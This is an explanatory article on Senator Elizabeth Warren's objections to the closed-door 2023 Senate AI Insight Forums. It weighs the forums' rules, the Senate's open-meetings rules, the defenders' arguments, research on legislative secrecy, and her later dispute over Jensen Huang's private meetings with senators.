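# Elizabeth Warren's objections to the closed-door Senate AI Insight Forums

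## What were the AI Insight Forums, and what rules governed the first one?

The AI Insight Forums were nine private meetings on artificial intelligence that four US senators ran between September and December 2023. Invited company heads, advocates, union leaders and academics talked with one another while other senators listened. The first forum, on 13 September 2023, drew by far the most attention. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and 19 other guests met in a Senate room closed to the press and the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren and a few colleagues attended and objected to the closed doors and to a rule that kept senators from asking questions.

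Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York, created the forums. As Senate Majority Leader, he led the party in control of the chamber and had the main say over which bills the full Senate took up. He hosted the forums with Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had called for breaking up the big technology companies. In criticizing the forums, she was criticizing her own party leader's project, and the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) pointed out that she sat on his leadership team.

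### Why Schumer wanted something besides hearings

Congress normally learns about a subject through hearings, formal committee sessions in which senators question witnesses, usually in public and on the record. In a June 2023 speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Schumer argued that hearings alone would not be enough for AI (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*). He said Congress had decades of experience with labor, health care and defense but almost none with AI, where even the experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask. He also said the technology was moving so fast that a law could be outdated by the time it passed. He thought hearings were a poor way to learn, because each senator gets about five minutes and asks about something different. He wanted developers and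 skeptics to argue in one room until some consensus emerged, "doing years of work in a matter of months."

Schumer did not propose ending committee hearings. In the same speech he called the committees the "key drivers" of Congress's work on AI. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum* records him telling the Senate, a week before the first forum, that committees had already held at least eight hearings on AI. The four host senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, later gave another reason for the forums, which was that AI does not fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. This is a fair point, because a Judiciary Committee hearing is for that committee's members, while Schumer could invite all 100 senators to a forum.

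The complaint about five-minute questioning is weaker. Senate rules don't limit how long a senator may question a witness, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Several committees have adopted limits, and a committee that found five minutes too short could change its rule. Schumer's argument is at least as good a reason to allow longer questioning as to eliminate it.

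VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Schumer described the format in July at an event at IBM's New York headquarters. He said the guests would talk to one another and answer questions "while senators and our staffs and others just listen." But Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate*, written about the same event, said one aim of the forums was to let senators ask basic questions without fear of looking ignorant. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. VentureBeat also noted that Schumer had not mentioned in July that the first forum would be closed.

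### The day itself

The schedule, which Axios obtained the week before, set out a three-hour morning session, an hour's break and a three-hour afternoon session. Seddiq's preview for Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, reported that Schumer was to moderate the morning session, with all 22 guests present, and Rounds the afternoon session. Some executives planned to leave at lunch, and Schumer asked them to send a high-ranking deputy in their place.

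Each guest first had three minutes to speak on a topic of his or her choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a group discussion, according to the Associated Press's report that evening, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). If all 22 guests kept to time, their speeches took a little over an hour, leaving just under two hours of the morning for discussion.

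VentureBeat's guest list has twelve people who ran or had founded a technology company, or had once run one:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, from the newer AI companies
- Musk of Tesla and X, Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Arvind Krishna of IBM and Alex Karp of Palantir
- Gates and Eric Schmidt, former chief executives of Microsoft and Google

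Two more guests led trade associations, one for aerospace companies and one for film studios. Three of the other eight came from unions: Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation), Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild. Maya Wiley and Janet Murguía led civil rights organizations. Rumman Chowdhury and Tristan Harris had each co-founded a nonprofit concerned with the effects of technology. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, was the only academic.

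*US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record of the forums for Tech Policy Press, reports that around 60 percent of the guests came from well-known technology companies. The guest list roughly matches that figure. Technology companies accounted for 12 of the 22 guests (55 percent), and adding the two trade associations brings the total to 14 (64 percent), so industry had a majority either way.

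All 100 senators were invited. According to Axios (2023), Schumer told reporters that more than 60 came to the morning session, while Miller's figure is more than 65.

Most of what outsiders know of the conversation comes from Schumer. He said that day, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, that he had asked everyone in the room to raise a hand if they thought government should have a role in regulating AI, and that everyone did. The question was so broad that agreeing committed them to little. The guests did not agree on whether companies should need a license for some kinds of AI, according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023), and Krishna spoke against the idea. Musk and Schmidt raised the risk that AI could threaten human existence, Zuckerberg brought up open-source models, and the afternoon discussion covered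 health care and job losses.

### The rules for senators, press and guests

The notice sent to senators with the schedule encouraged all of them to attend and listen, but said the format "will not afford Senators the opportunity to provide remarks or to ask questions." It added that "this and future" forums were "structured as a dialogue between experts rather than a traditional committee hearing or briefing." Read strictly, the notice banned questions only at the 13 September forum and applied only the general design to later ones, though a senator reading the two sentences together would have expected the same treatment each time. Staff could also attend on the same terms, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

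Under the notice, only the 60 or so senators in the audience had to stay silent. Schumer and Rounds, as moderators, could ask what they liked, and the guests could question one another, so a union president could put a question to Zuckerberg. Schumer told Axios (2023) that he had telephoned each of the 22 guests and promised the critics of AI ample time to ask questions, and that the chief executives had faced "some very tough questions." Seddiq also described the sessions as guided questions and answers among the guests.

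The organizers kept out the press and the public and promised a readout afterwards. Schumer briefed reporters after each session, and his office released his opening speech. In it, he told his colleagues that their job was to "listen and learn" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*).

The rules on what guests could repeat outside are less clear. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) report in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that one guest would describe the morning only anonymously, citing the rules of the closed forum. Others evidently felt free to talk. Musk spoke to reporters during a break, and Chowdhury told Roll Call, under her own name, that Schmidt had proposed $32 billion in AI funding.

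### How the forum differed from a hearing

The table sets the first forum beside an ordinary Senate committee hearing, as the Congressional Research Service and the Senate's own rules describe one.

| | Committee hearing | First AI Insight Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the speakers | The committee, which can usually compel attendance by subpoena; the minority party may call its own witnesses for at least a day | The host senators, by invitation |
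| Who asks questions | Each senator on the committee in turn, often with written questions afterwards | The moderators and the guests |
| Who watches | The press and the public, unless the committee votes to close the session | Senators and their staff |
| What record remains | A full transcript or recording, online within 21 business days if the session was open | Schumer's published remarks and whatever guests chose to tell reporters |
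| Oath | Any senator may administer one to a witness | None |

The oath matters least of these differences. The Congressional Research Service notes that most committees rarely require one at hearings on legislation and keep it mainly for investigations and nominations, so the same executives might well have testified unsworn at a hearing on AI policy.

The missing record matters much more. A committee must keep a full transcript or recording of even a closed meeting, unless a majority of its members vote not to. Schumer and his co-hosts did not have to keep either. Miller, who was trying to collect everything public about the forum, found official statements, remarks to reporters and leaks. A secret hearing would normally have left the Senate with more of a record for its own use than this forum did.

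On 12 September, the day before the forum, two Senate subcommittees held public hearings on AI. *Leader Schumer Holds the Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023), a summary for clients by the law firm Mintz, covers both hearings and the forum. The firm could quote individual senators from the hearings and match them to particular bills, but for the forum it had to rely on Schumer's comments to the press. It could only guess at what the guests had discussed about health care, one of the main topics.

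### Did the Senate's rules allow a closed meeting?

The Senate's open-meetings rule, paragraph 5(b) of Rule XXVI in the *Standing Rules of the Senate*, requires every committee and subcommittee meeting, including hearings, to be open to the public. To close a meeting, one member must make a motion and another must second it. The committee may then go into closed session only to discuss whether one of six listed grounds applies, and a majority of its members must approve the closure in an open, recorded vote. One vote can cover meetings on the same subject for up to 14 days.

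The grounds are narrow:

1. secrets of national defense or foreign relations
2. the committee's own staff and internal management
3. matters that would accuse or disgrace a person, or clearly invade someone's privacy
4. the identity of informers and agents, or details of a criminal case that must stay secret
5. trade secrets and confidential commercial information, under certain conditions
6. anything else that law or regulation requires to be kept confidential

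A general discussion of whether and how to regulate AI fits none of these. The fifth comes closest, since most of the guests came from competing companies. But it covers only information about a particular person or company, and only if an Act of Congress requires confidentiality, or if the government received the information in confidence and disclosing it would cause undue competitive harm. Three-minute remarks on a topic of the speaker's choice would seldom qualify. The list also doesn't include a wish for franker conversation.

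These rules bind committees, but no committee held the forum. A note to the rules defines "each committee" as including standing, select and special committees. The Senate AI Working Group, which hosted all nine forums, was none of these, just four senators who had agreed to work together. The text of the rule therefore didn't require them to vote or cite a listed ground before closing the forum to the public, or to provide a transcript. They also lacked a standing committee's power to issue subpoenas, so every guest was free to decline.

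More than 60 senators attended, so several committees probably had a majority of their members present. But the rule did not apply, because those members had come as individual senators and Rule XXVI depends on which body is meeting. If the Commerce Committee had invited the same 22 people to have the same conversation, it would have had to let the public in.

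## What did Warren object to, and which senators agreed with her?

Warren started criticizing the forum two days before it met and was still criticizing it as she walked out. Her main public statements came in this order:

- On 11 September she told Bloomberg Government that the forum let the tech industry lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them," as Seddiq reported.
- On 12 September she told NBC News that tech billionaires wanted to lobby "behind closed doors with no questions asked," which was "just plain wrong." CryptoSlate's *Elizabeth Warren criticizes upcoming closed-door AI summit between senators, tech leaders* quotes the interview and gives its date.
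- On the morning of 13 September the Washington Examiner quoted her as saying that billionaires who wanted rules to protect their "near-monopolies" could lobby for them in public.
- Later that day she complained to reporters that the guests sat at a big round table while senators asked nothing. "That's the setup," she said, according to The Washington Times (2023).
- On her way out she told Raw Story, a news site, that the format set a "terrible precedent."

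Warren did attend. She had said beforehand that she would go to hear the opening pitches, according to NBC News Clone's *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, a reformatted copy of the NBC story. Asked whether she had raised her concerns with Schumer, she said he "knows my views on it."

There are five arguments in these remarks, and some are much better than others.

### Senators could not question the guests

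Warren told Raw Story that the people of Massachusetts "did not send me here not to ask questions." A senator who can ask questions chooses the subject and can press a witness who dodges. At the forum, Schumer and Rounds chose the subjects. The other guests could challenge a chief executive, but those who knew the technology best were mostly executives, and several did business with one another. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Nvidia sold chips to many of the companies represented there. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who otherwise found the morning helpful, told Raw Story she guessed the rule against senators' questions was a courtesy to some of the guests, "so that they would not get challenged."

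On 12 September, Warren called for an investigation into Elon Musk and Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX, after claims that he may have limited the Ukrainian military's access to it. She and Musk both attended the forum the next day, but she said she was not able to confront him about it, according to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), an NPR report. At a hearing, she could have asked him whether he had limited access, when, and on whose authority. She could also have followed up on a vague answer, and his reply would have been in the transcript.

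This is a real loss, but Starlink in Ukraine has little to do with AI policy, and a moderator could reasonably have rejected the question to keep the discussion on AI. Warren wanted to hold powerful executives to account for whatever they had done, while Schumer had invited them to help senators understand AI. Her example is a good argument for calling Musk before a committee but a weaker one against the forum.

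A hearing would have let Warren question witnesses only if one of her own committees had held it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to a Judiciary subcommittee on 12 September, but Warren would not normally have been able to question him there either, because she did not sit on the Judiciary Committee.

Warren's claim that the executives could lobby "with no questions asked" was not literally true. The moderators and guests could ask questions aloud, and the NBC story reported that senators could submit written ones. Her claim that nobody would push back was also too strong, given the union leaders and civil rights advocates on the guest list. Fox News' *Warren blasts closed-door Senate AI meeting, calls for immediate regulation* reported that after the event she criticized the decision to let only moderators question the speakers. That criticism was more accurate, though it still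 left out the guests' questions to one another.

Still, there was probably less questioning than the schedule suggested. Raw Story reported that Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, left after hearing more than two hours of opening speeches, about twice what the time limit allowed. If that is right, the morning session had less than an hour left for discussion. Written questions were a poor substitute, because senators can't interrupt an evasive written answer and the host senators couldn't compel guests to reply.

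### The press and the public could not watch

Warren said she did not understand why the organizers had barred the press. She also said that most of the guests wanted innovation but also safety. That position was already well known, which suggests a stronger version of her argument than the one she gave. Closing the doors gained the Senate very little if the executives only repeated what they say in public, and if they said something different, voters had a good reason to want to hear it.

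Secrecy also makes it harder to hold people to what they said. Schumer announced the show of hands for regulation, so critics could remind a chief executive of it if the company later fought every bill. But outsiders could not check what else that executive had supported or opposed unless someone in the room told them.

### Company heads could lobby for rules that protect them

In the NBC interview, Warren said the executives wanted to shape regulation so that today's tech billionaires "continue to dominate and make money." She didn't explain how regulation would do that. Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican who skipped the forum, gave the usual explanation the next day. Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* reports that he wasn't surprised that people who run big companies favor regulation, since only they can afford to deal with regulators. Google can easily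 afford a rule that costs every AI developer several million dollars a year, but the same rule may put a startup out of business.

Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, offers some evidence that the tech leaders' recommendations largely tracked their companies' interests. Zuckerberg, for example, praised open-source AI two months after Meta made its Llama 2 model free to the public. But the executives had different interests and did not all push for the same rules.

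Licensing is an awkward issue for Warren. Communications Daily described her bill with Senator Lindsey Graham as the first to envision AI licensing, but in remarks that IBM released before the forum, Arvind Krishna opposed a licensing regime because it would "favor large, well-funded incumbents and limit competition." That is very close to Warren's own worry about regulation. IBM is itself a large incumbent and may have had other reasons to dislike licenses. Even so, company heads can oppose a rule that would protect them or support one that is good policy, so knowing who lobbied for a rule doesn't settle whether it is good.

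Warren wanted the executives to lobby in public, not to stop lobbying. Rivals and critics outside the room, including the small companies that Schumer had not invited, could then have answered Krishna or Zuckerberg point by point.

### Senators could not test their views on one another

Warren's least noticed complaint was about her colleagues. "There's no interaction," she told Raw Story, and "no bumping against each other on any of these issues." Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, the Senate's device for blocking a vote by prolonging debate. More than 60 senators attended that morning, and they could have found out where they agreed on licensing or liability instead of taking notes.

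I think this is one of her better points about the forum, but her remedy does little for it.

At a hearing, senators take turns questioning witnesses and seldom address one another. They argue among themselves mostly on the floor, in private, and at markups, where committee members amend a bill. A closed room may even help them argue with one another, as long as they are free to talk.

### The format set a precedent

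Raw Story quoted only two words of Warren's on this, "terrible precedent." She was presumably worried that if a majority leader could avoid the open-meetings rule by gathering most of the Senate without any committee, later leaders could do the same whenever an open hearing would be inconvenient. Schumer had already planned eight more forums when she spoke.

### Her remedy, and whether oaths matter

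Warren favored public hearings instead. "We have a forum for doing that. It's called a hearing," she told the Washington Examiner, adding that senators get to ask tough questions there and that witnesses are "in some cases" sworn in. Oaths are rare at hearings on legislation.

Raw Story went further and argued that senators had surrendered one of their biggest powers, because an executive who never takes an oath cannot commit perjury. This is true of perjury but misleading, because lying without an oath can also be a crime. The general perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. 1621, applies to a person who swears to tell the truth and then willfully states something material that he or she does not believe. (It also covers written declarations signed under penalty of perjury.) A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a federal matter,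 and it requires no oath. Both crimes normally carry up to five years in prison.

In Congress, however, section 1001 covers only administrative matters, documents that the law or a rule requires, and any "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office. An unsworn witness who lies in a committee's investigation can therefore go to prison. It is less clear whether a hearing held only to collect opinions on a bill counts as a review.

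The statute was even less likely to cover the forum. A prosecutor would have had to persuade a court that Schumer's working group acted with the authority of an "office" of Congress, and that a discussion meant to educate senators was an investigation or review. That argument would probably have failed. The guests probably did face less legal risk than hearing witnesses, mainly because no committee had called them. Swearing them in might not have changed that, because the perjury statute requires an oath that federal law authorizes. Without a transcript, it would also have been hard to prove what anyone had said.

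### What Warren wanted Congress to pass

Warren also used the day to promote the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which she and Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had introduced in July 2023. A summary quoted by Fox News describes an independent, bipartisan regulator to police the biggest platforms, such as Facebook, Google and Amazon, with a mandate to promote competition, protect privacy and prevent harm online. Warren told reporters that the bill covered AI as well. When The Washington Times asked whether it or any other AI bill would pass before the 2024 election, she did not sound optimistic.

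Her other objection was to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. According to Axios, she told reporters that the companies in the room were the only ones that got "special treatment," because of Section 230, and that Congress needed a tech bill to address it "head on." Confino took "special treatment" to mean that the forum shielded the companies from public view, but the fuller quotation in Axios is about liability. Her claim was also too broad, because Section 230 protects small websites as well as large ones and matters far more to Meta than to a chipmaker like Nvidia.

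### The senators who agreed with her

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was her most outspoken ally. He refused to attend, calling the forum "a giant cocktail party" for Big Tech, according to The Washington Times. He told Raw Story that he would prefer all the guests to testify under oath, and that the meeting should at least be open to the public. He and Warren wanted much the same procedure but differed over the guests. Warren was willing to hear the executives' views on regulation, while Hawley told the Washington Examiner that he had "no interest in that project." He wanted them to answer for what they did with people's private data. He also dismissed the union leaders, civil rights advocates and academics as a way to make the guest list look better.

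John Thune of South Dakota, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, had a more practical complaint. He told NBC that the forum was "flashy and high-profile" but "not efficient," because senators could not ask questions there, while committees were already holding hearings and drafting bills. He hoped the Senate would use regular order, the usual path of a bill through committee. The NBC story does not quote him on monopolies or the exclusion of the press.

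Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, agreed with Warren only about the secrecy. According to the NPR report, she did not understand why the meeting was closed, but she called it helpful and historic. She told Axios that the input was speeding up the work of her committee, which would have had to handle much of any AI legislation.

Graham did not attend either. Communications Daily reported that he compared the forum to legislators trying to solve alcohol problems by meeting with beer distributors, and that he did not want social media companies advising on AI until Congress had them "under control." Like Rubio, he objected to the choice of advisers, which holding the forum in public would not have changed.

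Apart from Cantwell, all of these critics were Republicans. Other senators, including some of Warren's usual allies, defended the format.

### The same argument about Jensen Huang

Warren has since made the same case against Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia and one of the 22 guests in 2023. On 3 December 2025, Huang met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. The dispute was about exports of AI chips to China. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang should "testify publicly and under oath" instead of pushing his agenda in secret meetings (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang courts Washington amid China chip export debate*). Rounds, who had co-hosted the forums, also attended the meeting and called it "a very healthy discussion" (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*).

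Warren's objections fit Huang's meeting better than the forum, which was open to all 100 senators and included critics as well as executives. Huang's meeting excluded all Democrats. It was also easier for her to criticize, since doing so meant opposing the other party rather than her own leader.

Six months later she tried her remedy by inviting Huang to a public hearing on AI on 11 June. Her letter of 4 June 2026 offered him five minutes for testimony, followed by questions from senators (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). He declined and offered to host lawmakers at Nvidia's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. Warren answered in a press release of 8 June that Americans deserved "answers in a public forum" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

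In July, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had a private dinner with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Warren asked why he could not find "even an hour" to answer questions in public. Huang also discussed open-source models with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on 28 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026).

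Huang testified in public on 3 December 2026, a year to the day after the first private meeting. He had not come when Warren invited him. By November he faced reports of chip smuggling and of his relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked him to appear and threatened subpoenas if he refused, according to Pringle (2026), in *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*. Warren opened her remarks by thanking Scott for holding the hearing "here in public," according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

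The hearing gave some support to her view of what questioning can achieve. In his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that no company alone could stop smuggling and that he had seen media reports of "possible diversion" of chips to China. Under oath, he told Scott more plainly that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The difference is modest, and he might have said the same in private, where House members had questioned him for more than 11 hours two days earlier. But the public heard this answer, and senators can quote it back to him.

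Warren will soon have more say over such hearings. She is preparing to take over as chair of the Banking Committee, according to Political Wire's *Elizabeth Warren’s Nvidia Moment Rattles Washington* (2026).

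## How did the organizers and other senators defend the format?

Warren objected to the closed doors and the ban on senators' questions. Mike Rounds came closest to answering these objections. Most of her colleagues' replies were about other things, such as who the guests were or how much work the committees were doing.

### Grandstanding and embarrassment

According to NBC News Clone, Rounds defended keeping the public out as a way to avoid "grandstanding" in front of cameras and to help lawmakers feel "comfortable" asking about a topic they might not know much about.

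The second reason echoes an aim Axios reported in July and conflicts with the ban on questions in the same way. Senators could submit written questions, but they could do that without embarrassment whether or not the press was in the room. Cynthia Lummis told Raw Story that she had been surprised to hear that algorithms can reinforce discrimination: "how could an algorithm do that?" She could not ask Deborah Raji, a guest who studies exactly that, during the session, but she was willing to raise the question with a reporter.

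The point about grandstanding is better, but it doesn't justify both closing the forums and barring senators from speaking. Senators who can't speak can't grandstand even on live television, and the organizers could have let them talk in a closed room, where they have much less reason to grandstand. Rounds may also have been thinking of the guests, since company heads and union presidents grandstand too, but that would be a reason only to close the doors.

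A more practical reason for keeping senators silent was time. Giving 60 senators three minutes each would have filled the three-hour morning session, though Schumer could have taken questions from ten of them.

Rounds was right that members of Congress have a motive to perform. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, the political scientist Ju Yeon Park studied transcripts of 12,820 House committee hearings. She had online workers compare 3,000 short passages in pairs and pick the more opinionated one, then used their choices to train a model that scored about a million statements from 0 to 100. The same member scored higher in the minority party than in the majority, by 0.6 points under divided government and 1.3 points when one party held both the House and the presidency. These effects are small, since a typical member's score varied by about 4.3 points between Congresses. Committee chairs'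 statements scored about 4.4 points lower than other members' statements, which gives some support to the hosts' decision to leave the questions to moderators.

Park later found that when members grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress, their share of the vote tends to rise, according to Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021).

Park used only public hearings, so her data can't show how much less members grandstand in private. Her definition also covers questions meant to embarrass or attack a witness, so a rule that stops grandstanding can easily stop tough questioning too. In one example from her training material, a member praises a program and asks why the witness proposed cutting it by nearly 40 percent. Park's workers were supposed to mark that as the more grandstanding of two statements, but it is also a good question. Warren's questions to Musk about Starlink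 might have scored high as well.

Senators may be able to reduce grandstanding without closing the doors. LSE's *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (2024), which summarizes a separate study, predicts that grandstanding will continue without changes that include a focus on specific proposals. A public hearing on a draft AI bill would at least have provided that focus.

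### Experts in one room

Schumer mainly argued, much as he had in June, that senators needed expert help with such a technical subject and that the experts should hear one another. On the Senate floor the day before the forum, he spoke of getting them "together in one room." Martin Heinrich added that a divided Congress could legislate on AI only through a bipartisan effort, according to MeriTalk. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither explains why the public could not watch.

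Schumer also told Axios that he wanted to follow the model of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to support semiconductor manufacturing and research. Both parties would work on AI legislation, and committees would draw on technical information from the forums. The comparison is only partly apt, because chipmakers had a strong reason to help Congress write a law that would pay them. Confino puts the law's funding at around $280 billion. Some of the forum's guests wanted public money too, but Schumer was asking companies to help design rules that would restrict them. He recognized the difference, telling Axios he was sure companies would dislike some of the details.

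He said the company heads faced "very tough questions" but did not say who asked them. The questions must have come from the other guests or the hosts. Aides had told NBC that Heinrich and Todd Young would join the two moderators in the discussion, so at most four senators had a speaking part. The AI critics on the guest list probably asked most of the hard questions, given Schumer's promise to them.

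Attendees' comments as they left are the best evidence of how tough the questions were. John Hickenlooper told Raw Story that the session was "pretty cordial" and that he had expected more sniping. Musk saw little disagreement, according to The Washington Times, though other attendees called the meeting both spirited and civil. People can ask hard questions politely, but these accounts don't suggest that anyone put the executives under much pressure.

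### An addition to committee hearings

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary subcommittee that had questioned Brad Smith of Microsoft the day before. He told NBC that the forums were "not supplanting the committee structure" and that no senator had to attend.

He was right about the committees. The Washington Examiner reported that the Senate would have held around a dozen hearings on AI by the end of that week. By October the year's total was more than 15, according to Schumer in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also answered senators' questions in public before Smith did. He testified before the same subcommittee in May 2023 and called regulation "essential."

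These hearings are good evidence against the fear that the forums would replace public scrutiny. They also weaken the case for secrecy, since Altman had already said in public what everyone at the forum agreed to when Schumer asked for a show of hands. However, the hearings did not give Warren a chance to question Musk or Zuckerberg about AI.

The argument that attendance was voluntary is weaker. Senators who stayed away, as Josh Hawley did, missed their only chance to hear the discussion firsthand, and Warren objected to how the hosts treated the senators who came.

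Blumenthal also told the Washington Examiner that he had met privately with Smith before the hearing, and that he would learn from any source willing to help protect the public. Senators routinely meet privately with executives, so privacy alone would be an odd reason to object to the forum. But Blumenthal could ask Smith whatever he liked in his own office, which senators could not do at the forum.

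### The guest list

Young called the criticism from Warren and Hawley "unhelpful" and challenged them to name the experts they wanted as a counterweight. "Who do they think should be on the list who's not on the list?" he asked in the Washington Examiner. Hawley offered no names in the article. He expected "self-serving advice" from the tech executives and said it was telling that Schumer had turned to them.

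Hawley could have answered better by pointing out that the list had only one academic and no small AI startups. Schumer accepted part of this criticism after the forum, when he told Axios that later forums would include smaller companies. Young's challenge also did not address Warren's main point, since she could have approved of all 22 guests and still wanted to question them in public.

Rounds defended the guest list by pointing out that the guests "compete with one another" and had different views. Competition gives Google a reason to correct a misleading claim by Microsoft, but not one that helps both companies, such as an exaggerated estimate of a new rule's cost. Senators had to rely on the unions, civil rights groups and other critics in the room to correct claims of that kind.

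Two other senators, neither of them an ally of the tech industry, saw no problem with the forum. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who was investigating whether Meta and Google suppressed conservative content, called Warren's objections "an odd idea." He said senators should hear from everybody involved and make up their own minds. Warren was also willing to hear from the executives, so his argument did not address her objections.

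Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent and often Warren's ally on corporate power, told the Washington Examiner that the forum was about "having a dialogue and listening." Nearly all the senators could only listen while the guests held the discussion.

### What the audience gained

Lummis's account is the best evidence for the format. She had missed all three AI briefings that Schumer held for the whole Senate over the summer, and she had worried that the big names at the forum would say nothing useful. Afterwards she told Raw Story that she was "really glad" she went. She had filled a notebook with notes, including Musk's warning about "civilization risk," a term new to her, and had learned why AI systems might need audits.

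Her remark that the ban on questions might have been a courtesy to some guests was a guess, and Schumer's account of tough questions suggests otherwise. But her remark shows that the rule could look that way even to a senator who liked the forum.

John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, thought the fact that the guests had met mattered more than what they said. They were competitors who didn't normally sit down together, and he hoped that seeing the senators' interest would lead them to talk more. Because his point was about the guests, it would have applied even with far fewer senators in the room. Hickenlooper mostly praised the tone.

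John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was less impressed. He told The Washington Times that he had heard little about how to regulate AI and that senators were not close to agreeing on a framework.

The forum probably taught some senators the basics, and its famous guests may have drawn people like Lummis who had skipped the briefings. But none of the gains she described depended on secrecy, since she could have learned about audits and algorithmic discrimination just as well with reporters in the room.

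### Does secrecy help legislators?

Some political scientists think Congress needs more privacy. Sarah Binder and Frances Lee make the case in a chapter of an American Political Science Association report on political negotiation, drawing on earlier research, past deals and conversations with Barney Frank, a former House committee chairman. They argue that legislators tend to stick to their party's message in public. In private, each side can offer an unpopular concession in exchange for something else, without its supporters hearing about the concession before there is a deal.

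One of their examples is the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. Henry Waxman, a liberal Democrat, wanted limits on pesticides in raw food, while the Republican Tom Bliley wanted to repeal a strict rule on processed food. They agreed on one standard for both, and Waxman credited the deal partly to their trust that neither would reveal what the other had been willing to concede.

A closer parallel to the forum is a July 2013 meeting in which 98 senators discussed a filibuster dispute behind closed doors. John Boozman, an Arkansas Republican, said there was "no rancor at all" and that the tone would have been different on television. Those senators were there to talk to one another, which Warren said was missing in 2023.

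The evidence that secrecy produces agreements is mixed. LegBranch's *The power of privacy in legislative negotiations* describes a 2017 survey experiment with 205 state legislators, who read about a budget negotiation to be held either in public or in private. Those given the private version thought a compromise was more likely but were less willing to attend. In a separate survey, 79 percent of the public preferred that legislators work out compromises in public meetings.

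That experiment measured what legislators expected to happen. Harden and Kirkland (2020), in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, studied what legislatures did after states passed open-meetings laws and after some legislatures exempted themselves. They found that these changes had virtually no effect on whether budgets passed on time, how polarized the legislatures were, or how many bills they passed. This is better evidence than a survey, though legislators may have kept making deals in private conversations that the laws didn't cover.

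None of these studies covers a session in which outside companies address silent legislators. Lee (2019) makes the nearest argument in *Congressional Transparency*, her testimony to a House committee. She noted that a president's advisers may censor themselves if they fear public condemnation, and the forum's guests could have felt the same way. Some didn't need privacy for their opening remarks, since IBM released Krishna's and Axios obtained a copy of Zuckerberg's. They may have been franker in the discussion that followed.

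But most of Lee's testimony counts against the forum. She wanted privacy so that members could talk frankly among themselves, away from lobbyists, who follow open meetings far more closely than the public does. Schumer's forum admitted company heads, excluded the public, and kept most members from talking.

In *The Limits of Legislative Transparency*, Binder gives the organizers more support by pointing out that private talks on the Senate's 2013 immigration bill did not prevent open debate in committee and on the floor. Schumer promised that AI bills would go through committees too. Unlike the forum, however, the 2013 talks were negotiations over a bill.

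### Sanders's private briefing in 2026

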